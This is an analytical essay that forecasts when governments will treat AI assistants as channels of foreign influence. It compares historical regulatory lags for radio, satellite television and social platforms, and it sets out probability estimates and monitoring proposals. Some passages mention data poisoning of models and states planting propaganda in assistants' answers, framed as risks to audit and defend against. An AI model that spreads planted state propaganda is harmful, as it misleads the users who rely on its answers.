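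Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting for large building projects, where planners are too optimistic and there are many years of past results to compare. His cost data covered 70 years, and the rail projects in it exceeded their cost forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent. He warns that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can fail to predict unprecedented outcomes.

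### The lags side by side

The table gives every lag in years from first service. A dash means the history gives no clear date. For the United States, the satellite television lag starts from Al Jazeera's launch.

| Technology and government | First service | First official objection | Standing body | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Britain | November 1922 | 8 (December 1930) | 15 (January 1938) | 15 (April 1938) |
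| Radio, Germany | October 1923 | 1 (1924) | – | 3 (1926) |
| Radio, United States | November 1920 | 16 to 17 (1937) | 20 (February 1941) | none by 1941 |
| Satellite television, Soviet Union | October 1976 | −14 (September 1962) | – | – |
| Satellite television, China | 1991 | – | – | −1 (May 1990) |
| Satellite television, Iran | 1991 | – | – | about 4 (early 1995) |
| Satellite television, United States | November 1996 | 5 (October 2001) | 7 (February 2004) | none |
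| Social platforms, United States | September 2006 | 10 (January 2017) | 11 (autumn 2017) | none |
| Social platforms, EU | September 2006 | 8½ (March 2015) | 9 (September 2015) | 16 (October 2022) |
| Social platforms, China | September 2006 | – | – | nearly 3 (July 2009) |
| Ranked feeds, United States | September 2006 | 14 (August 2020) | none | 17½ (April 2024), TikTok only |
| Ranked feeds, EU | September 2006 | 11½ (April 2018) | 16½ (April 2023) | 16 (October 2022) |
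| Ranked feeds, China | August 2012 | – | – | 9½ (March 2022) |

Other starting points give shorter lags. For British radio, the first objection came less than a year after wide reach (about 1930 to December 1930) and eight days after the first hostile use. The corresponding lags were about five years (2010 to 2015) and about one year for platforms in the EU; eight years (2008 to 2017) and nearly three years for platforms in the United States; and nine years (1928 to 1937) and about four years for American radio. Nobody has established a first hostile use for assistants, so a forecast has to start from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

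The simplest forecast adds the median lag, which is the middle value when the lags are in order.

| Mark | Median lag in years | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official objection | 8½ | mid-2031 | EU, May 2024; United States, April 2025 |
| Standing body | 13 | late 2035 | EU, early 2024; United States, June 2025 |
| Binding rule | 9½ | mid-2032 | China, July 2023; EU, June 2024 |

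All three forecasts were wrong by years, and comparing each government only with its own past does not correct them. The United States took 5 to 17 years to first object in four earlier cases, but nearly 2½ years for assistants. The EU took 8½ and 11½ years in its two earlier cases, but 1½ years to object to an assistant. Only China stayed within its earlier range, because it had already acted quickly on satellite dishes and platforms.

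The medians also leave out the entries marked "none", which include the slowest cases. Counting those entries as longer than any dated lag raises the median for a binding rule from 9½ years to 15½ and moves the forecast to 2038.

One forecast is still open, because the United States has no binding rule on AI assistants based on concerns about influence. The closest is an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed on 24 July 2026, which is binding but addresses espionage and hacking. It told civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems, along with other firms' products built on them. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), DHS cited DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese intelligence services' legal access to data, the tracking of users and possible malware.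 Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, also reports concerns about data protection and malware.

### The argument from history

The failed forecast relies on an argument that people often make more loosely, that governments were slow before and will be slow again. It has four premises:

1. Radio, satellite television, social platforms and recommender systems are separate tests of how governments react to a new medium.
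2. These four are typical of new media.
3. Assistants are spreading at a similar pace, to officials who are similarly unprepared.
4. Officials can see the misuse of assistants about as well as they could see the misuse of earlier media.

The four histories are not independent of one another. The Soviet Union feared satellites because it had spent decades jamming radio. Facebook supplies the start date for both platforms and ranked feeds, and the EU's Digital Services Act appears twice in the last column of the table. Counting the act once cuts the median lag for a binding rule from 9½ years to just under 7, and shortens the forecast by the same amount. Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people use the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to support much weaker reasoning. A true reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarities than this table has,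 so the table supports only an analogy.

The choice of cases is also biased, since all four became security concerns. Kahneman's expert gave his team its most important number when he counted the groups that never finished. The equivalent here would be a count of the media that governments never came to treat as channels of foreign influence, but nobody has a list of those. The submarine cable comes close to being such a medium, since the best candidate for an objection came some four decades after the first working cable.

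The House chairmen are similarly selective in the House Homeland Security Committee report. They compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment and Chinese drones, both of which Washington eventually restricted, though it restricted new foreign-made drones only in December 2025. They do not mention warnings about foreign technology that led to no restrictions.

Faster adoption cannot explain why the first American objection to AI assistants came after two and a half years, instead of the ten it took for social networks. ChatGPT reached a quarter of American adults about a year and a half after its release, only a few months faster than social networks, which took about two years from Facebook's opening to the public.

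Preparation better explains how quickly governments responded to AI assistants. The Digital Services Act became law a month before ChatGPT appeared, and China copied its registration rule for assistants from its rules on recommender systems. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which subjects it to the act's strictest duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued for this since 2023, because the act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT was about to gain web access. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they say they think the decision confirms that the act can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. Each medium therefore leaves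 laws and offices that governments can use for the next one, and lags should shorten unless a government dismantles them, as the United States partly did in 2025.

Misuse may be harder to detect because an assistant answers each person privately. MPs discovered Moscow's English talks within days by tuning in. A slant that affects everyone who asks about Taiwan is also easy to detect, as recent audits showed. But if a state had an assistant mislead one user in every thousand, chosen at random, an auditor would need about 3,000 test accounts for a 95 per cent chance that at least one would be misled. If the state chose its targets by job or employer, ordinary test accounts might never receive the misleading answers. Governments could therefore object early to assistants in general and still be late to notice an actual operation.

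### What moved earlier dates

A forecast that states its conditions is more useful than a single date. Foreign ownership, an attributed incident, an election and wide reach all preceded government action in the earlier histories, but some had more effect than others.

Foreign ownership had the largest effect in the United States, as the quick objection to TikTok showed. This suggests further restrictions on Chinese assistants. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, would bar all models from adversary countries from federal systems. It had not passed when DHS published its DeepSeek order in October (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The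 Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The risks that officials chose to publicise would show whether they were concerned about influence.

The House chairmen quote a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The phrase may mean little more than commercial standing, but American officials can easily cite it. Beijing could also reduce American exposure itself, as the chairmen add that it has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its best models. Washington has no reason to act against ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on grounds of ownership, because all three are American-owned. They are foreign in Europe, though, and a European government could start describing them as foreign if it quarreled with Washington.

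Governments act on an incident when an official body attributes it to a foreign state. The Louisiana hoax of 2014 led to no federal complaint, but the US government set up a standing body within a year of the intelligence agencies blaming Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. The Talarico video is closer to the Louisiana case, because nobody has shown that its makers tried to reach AI assistants. American-made assistants are most likely to become a security concern in Washington if better evidence of such an attempt emerges.

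Elections make governments respond to incidents faster. The European Commission opened its case against TikTok 23 days after the first round of Romania's presidential election, and it sent Microsoft its demand about Copilot just before a vote. France elects a president in the spring of 2027, a few months after ChatGPT's new duties begin, and a false story that assistants repeated there would test those duties early. Elections matter less for Chinese assistants in the United States, since many of the models run inside companies' customer service and coding tools, where few voters would ask about a candidate.

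Wide reach predicts objections poorly, since American officials took eight or nine years to object after a quarter of the public had a radio or a social network account. In the EU, however, the Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties at 45 million monthly users, and ChatGPT's search function has a reported 159.1 million, more than a third of the EU's population. American-made assistants will therefore attract most of the European scrutiny. In the United States, wide reach may slow restrictions on Chinese models, because companies that depend on them will resist a ban.

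If no government identifies who is behind an influence operation aimed at AI assistants, American restrictions on Chinese models will probably widen through purchasing rules that cite data and hacking risks, and Washington will leave domestic assistants alone. If a government does identify the source of such an operation near an American election, an official complaint is likely within a few months and a new office is possible. A general rule for domestic assistants would still be unlikely, because Congress passed no such rule for online platforms after 2016.

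The EU already has rules under the Digital Services Act, so the open question is enforcement. The act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened cases touching on information manipulation or elections against X after about four months, Meta after eight and TikTok after sixteen. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, and a similar interval from then would put a case between May 2027 and May 2028. These three cases are a small sample and an imperfect guide, because ChatGPT is designated as a search engine and the Commission opened no such case over Microsoft's Bing search engine in the months after its 2024 request for information.

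### Six events to check

The chances below are for the end of 2028. They are judgements informed by the histories, and no formula produced them.

| Event | What would count | What would not count | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States bars adversary-made models from federal systems because of influence | A law whose text or committee report names propaganda or censorship | A ban that cites only data or malware | 30% |
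| The EU opens a case against an assistant over elections or manipulation | Formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act | A request for documents | 50% |
| A government attributes an attempt to plant claims in assistants' answers | An official statement that names the state and gives evidence of intent | An audit in which an assistant repeats propaganda | 50% |
| A government body regularly tests assistants for foreign slant | At least two published rounds, a year or less apart, by the same method | A single evaluation | 60% |
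| A European government objects to an American assistant as a tool of US policy | A minister or parliament alleges a role for the US government | A complaint about errors or about an owner's own politics | 25% |
| The United States withdraws its recognition | Its AI testing centre, CAISI, closes or loses its duty to assess foreign influence | A new name or a smaller budget | 30% |

Attribution matters most of the six, because it would supply the missing date of first hostile use and make several of the others more likely. There is perhaps a 5 per cent chance that the United States will adopt a general rule against foreign influence through domestic assistants by the same date.

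### How earlier forecasts fared

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers published in February 2018, examined how criminals and states might misuse AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. The political dangers it listed included realistic fake videos of leaders. Within that period, in March 2022, a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender.

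*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that looked five years ahead, warned of personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts. No documented campaign has matched that description, and British experiments in 2025 found that tailoring an argument to a person made it very little more persuasive. The report also warned of automated floods of text that would drown out real information. This loosely describes the Pravda network, though that network's mass publishing came in 2024, after the five years had ended. Its warning that platforms could manipulate opinion through ranking described the fear that later lay behind the TikTok law.

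*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted the tools of influence better than the channel, since its political scenarios did not include an assistant that people consult and trust. The closest item was data poisoning, the corruption of the material that a model learns from, which the report listed under digital security as a way to sabotage models. ChatGPT arrived three months before the end of the five years the report covered. The forecasts cannot be scored strictly, because they described what to expect if defences did not improve and came without probabilities.

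Jack Clark, who helped write that report while at OpenAI, had moved to Anthropic by 2021, when he and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University proposed a remedy. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wanted governments to measure AI systems continuously and in-house, as they measure inflation, and to stop relying on occasional meetings of experts. They predicted that otherwise companies would deploy harmful systems that officials had no tools to address, surprised officials would make "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed" laws, and private interests would fill the gap with measurements that suited them.

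The predictions have a mixed record. Italy's four-week suspension of ChatGPT and the rush to restrict DeepSeek look like the reactions of surprised officials, although the EU had been drafting its AI Act since 2021. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings, ran the best-known early audits of propaganda in assistants, but university researchers have since run the largest. Governments did build testing bodies, so the condition attached to the predictions only partly held. None of the eight pilot projects in the proposal dealt directly with propaganda.

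*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group, 272 specialists, late in 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own, and ran for three rounds. When the experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, 22.1 per cent included disinformation and influence. That put it third, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so the experts chose disinformation and influence more often than chance would predict, though most did not put it in their top three.

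The same experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8 per cent over the five years. That category covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, so the figure is not a forecast of foreign campaigns. Saeri and colleagues caution that their panellists are risk specialists without a record of accurate prediction, and that such specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than proven forecasters do. They did not ask the panel when governments would act, so the study supports treating influence as a serious risk but offers little evidence about timing.

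### What a monitoring body could observe today

Whittlestone and Clark advised governments to test the AI systems any customer can buy, without access to companies' secrets. A body could already do this by putting a fixed set of questions to each leading assistant in several languages, recording the answers and cited sources, and repeating the test after every update. Greene and Shapiro's audit shows that this can be done at scale. Frequency matters as much as scale, since a monthly test would almost certainly have missed Grok's few hours of remarks about South Africa.

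A monitoring body could also ask AI assistants about a new rumour within hours of its appearing. It could download open-weight models and test them without the developer's knowledge. To find those models in other companies' products, it would need those companies to disclose which models they use.

The European Commission should get more information about ChatGPT from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine list risk assessments, independent audits, access to data and transparency reports among the duties that follow from ChatGPT's designation. These duties apply to the search function, so they may not cover answers that ChatGPT gives from its training alone.

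Only the developers hold real users' conversations with AI assistants, the hidden instructions and the records of which users received which version, much as only Facebook held the payment records that exposed the Internet Research Agency. Giving officials the conversations would be far more intrusive than transcribing Moscow's broadcasts, because people tell assistants about their health, work and politics. Totals would reveal much less about individuals. Google and Microsoft could report how many people asked about the Talarico accusation, and how many received the false answer, without sharing any conversations.
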